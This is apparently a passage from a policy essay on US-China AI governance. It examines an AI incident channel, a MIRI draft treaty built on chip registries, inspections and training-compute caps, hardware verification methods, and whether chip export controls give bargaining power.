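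Trump has also ruled out several things that an agreement on development would need. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and explained his reluctance to share with China by saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he told other Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, whereas China wants the United Nations to play a central role. But Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, CNA reported.

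Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. That seems a fair reading of both governments' behaviour. An incident channel is still worth having because, regardless of who makes the best chips, it requires little of either side and both would want to hear about an AI system attacking their networks.

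### A draft treaty built on the chip supply chain

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* was an early sketch of how the supply chain could enforce safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is much more detailed and includes the text of a treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will.

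The two proposals also differ on who would be in charge. O'Keefe imagined a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. The MIRI draft would use the same chokepoints but have China help control them. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under them would run the system.

#### Registering the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would move those chips into declared facilities, submit a register of their type, location and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not monitor a factory properly, it would have to stop making AI chips.

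The United States would have to register far more chips than anyone else, since it has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Companies would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within the country, and wait for the technical body's approval.

The United States would also lose its chip embargo. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, so Nvidia could normally sell its best chips to China as long as they went to monitored sites. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even within a member country, would need the Executive Council's consent, which either the United States or China could block. China could therefore stop Applied Materials from selling a machine to an American factory, just as the United States could stop ASML from selling one to SMIC.

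Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### Monitoring the data centres

Companies could keep their data centres and continue running existing AI models, but they would have to accept continuous checks. These could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors might also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

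For the United States, this would mean admitting foreign inspectors to buildings owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that this flexibility could damage the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

#### Limiting training

The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

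These limits are very low. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the draft would allow, and the threshold in Biden's executive order was 100 times higher than the draft's. A Chinese company can rent roughly 757 H100s without triggering the November 2026 rule. At 30 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits computation instead. Better algorithms would gradually make this limit ineffective by reducing the computation needed for a given ability. They cite a rate at which the computation needed falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, which is above the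 threshold in Biden's order. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

The limits would stop all frontier training in the United States, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead. A Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run in California. Congress would also have to ban some research and publications, which might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. The United States has restricted nuclear research in a similar way since 1946, but according to the draft's commentary, it is still unresolved whether the Constitution allows such restrictions when private researchers produce the secret information.

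The system of registers and inspectors does not depend on these numbers. A less drastic agreement could use it to check that developers had declared every run above 10²⁶ operations and tested the resulting models in an agreed way. Such an agreement would be much closer to what O'Keefe wanted. It would require reports and tests from American laboratories instead of a halt.

#### Inspecting suspected violations

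If a member had credible evidence of a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. This makes the draft easier for both to accept, but weakens it in the most important case, when one of them is suspected of a violation. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. The draft also protects people who report violations and allows them to report to any member government. The United States would have to promise not to punish an American engineer who told the Chinese government in good faith about an illegal training run.

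#### Penalising outsiders

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could add sanctions, and if a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, the draft would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres as a last resort. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters.

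The supplier would lose sales to every non-member, as suppliers already do to some buyers under export controls. Unlike export controls, the agreement would also commit members not to treat a justified and limited strike as an act of aggression, even when another member was the target. In principle, this would cover a Chinese operation against an American data centre that was breaking the rules. No American government seems likely to accept that, whatever its views on AI.

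The draft treaty does far better than American chip policy on the fourth test of a durable rule, which is whether it binds the supplier. It does so by giving up most of the control that makes dominance in chips attractive to the US government. The first test looks much harder to pass, because a new president who disliked the treaty would have unusually many reasons to leave it.

### How ready is the technology for checking?

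Scher and colleagues believe inspectors with constant physical access could enforce their draft today. Less intrusive monitoring would need better technology. Ansari's April 2026 paper assesses whether engineers could use 20 hardware-related methods now, after more engineering, or only after years of research.

| What a regulator wants to know or do | Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| See how much computing power a cloud customer uses | Providers' billing and usage records | Usable now |
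| Find out what is in a data centre | Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Notice that a large facility is running | Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection |
| Follow a chip from factory to disposal | Chip registry | Near-term |
| Find out where a chip is | Timing of its replies to known servers | Near-term |
| Count the operations a chip has performed | Meter on the chip | Needs research |
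| Prove how a developer trained a model | Cryptographic records of training | Needs research |
| Stop a chip from working without a licence | Off-switch on the chip | Needs research |
| Require several governments to approve a run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

The methods near the top are mostly good enough for export controls and domestic regulation. A treaty between rivals would benefit most from the methods near the bottom, because they could give each side evidence about the other's training without letting foreign inspectors study either side's models.

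Chip location is the most advanced of the new methods. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

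In November 2026 Nvidia announced location tracking for its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be. Both are useful for enforcing access rules, because they can help detect when a chip licensed for Malaysia has been moved to China. They would help less with conduct rules, because inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing from its location. They could still help with conduct rules later, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can check what it is computing.

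Usage is harder to verify. In one set of experiments, software analysing power use, network traffic and similar signals recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. The tests took place in cooperative conditions, and Ansari found no systematic study of how well the software performs when the operator tries to defeat it. He thinks a treaty should aim for checks that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make tamper-proof hardware.

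Meters built into chips would also have to be in wide use while control of chipmaking is still concentrated. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme that began in spring 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then the American lead in chips may be shrinking, so the meters might become common just as China learns to make advanced chips without them.

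Adding equipment to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and colleagues expect it to take one or two years once the technology is ready, but only if regulators already know where the chips are. This is a good reason to begin with a register of chips, even if political agreement is far off.

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem differently, into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding those already hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power. Known chips sit in buildings that inspectors can visit, and only a few factories can make new ones. As a last resort, governments could switch off the data centres or halt chip production.

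They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. Scher and colleagues make a similar judgement about their own draft, which sets a limit of 16 chips. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy, but one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

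An agreement with a high threshold is therefore much easier to verify than the MIRI draft, at least for now. If it covered only clusters big enough for frontier training, inspectors would need to find only large industrial sites. The number of unregistered chips grows every year, so delay makes the search harder even if the threshold stays the same.

### Does using the leverage destroy the trust?

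The concentration of chip production makes verification feasible because inspectors need to watch only a few factories. An agreement depends on China, the Netherlands and Taiwan keeping those factories open to inspection, but unilateral export controls encourage China to rebuild the supply chain outside American control.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms keep chips from being a permanent chokepoint, and that Washington's policy reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Because such controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, it advises other countries to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states.

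As an alternative, the article proposes that the United States and its partners combine limits on computation with controls on who may use powerful models and checks run by cloud companies. It warns that this will work only if the countries share the system, because separate national rules leave gaps. The proposal is sensible, but most of those cloud companies are American or Chinese, and a partner that distrusts Washington over chips has little reason to trust it over cloud access.

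China's attitude to the AI dialogue partly supports the concern about trust. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Megaspeed scandal, because Beijing saw the US administration fighting with itself and did not know whom to talk to. On this account, American inconsistency did more harm than strictness, and a strict rule that never changed might be easier to negotiate over than a mild one that three departments were arguing about.

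Defenders of export controls reply that they create bargaining power. China has little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres if it can already buy all the chips it wants, but if controls prevent that, an agreement can offer access to chips in return. The MIRI draft shows what such a bargain might look like, although it doesn't present its terms this way. China would accept limits and inspections and would get a presumption that it could buy Nvidia's best chips.

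The 2025 deal over the Affiliates Rule showed that the two governments can make such trades. So far, though, Washington has traded its controls for minerals and money. In September 2026 it could have asked for something on AI safety in return for chips, but it left chips out of the talks.

The reply also depends on how much the controls reduce China's trust in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending the embargo is worth 20 to China, and that China would lose 60 if it relied on an agreement and the United States then abused its position. The embargo makes an agreement more attractive to China only if it raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of abuse by less than 20/60, or about 33 percentage points. If the estimate rises from 30 to 50 percent, the expected loss grows by 12, which is less than 20, so the embargo has helped. If it rises from 30 to 70 percent, the expected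 loss grows by 24, and Washington would have done better not to impose the embargo.

A restriction also gives bargaining power only if the other side believes it can get the restriction lifted by changing its behaviour. China has good reason to doubt this. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must keep their lead, partly through "their access to the best chips". He also expected no change in the policy that makes the H200 the most advanced chip China may buy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On those terms, China would get better chips by waiting, and testing its models or opening its data centres would not get them sooner.

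The administration could change this fairly easily by stating what it wants in return for chips. For instance, it could offer to license a fixed number of better chips for Chinese data centres that accept inspections and report their largest training runs, and agree that American data centres would report theirs too. Beijing might refuse, since it has told its companies to rely less on foreign chips, and its interest in such an offer will probably fall as Huawei's chips improve. But until Washington makes such an offer, nobody can tell whether its control of chips would help it in a negotiation about safety.
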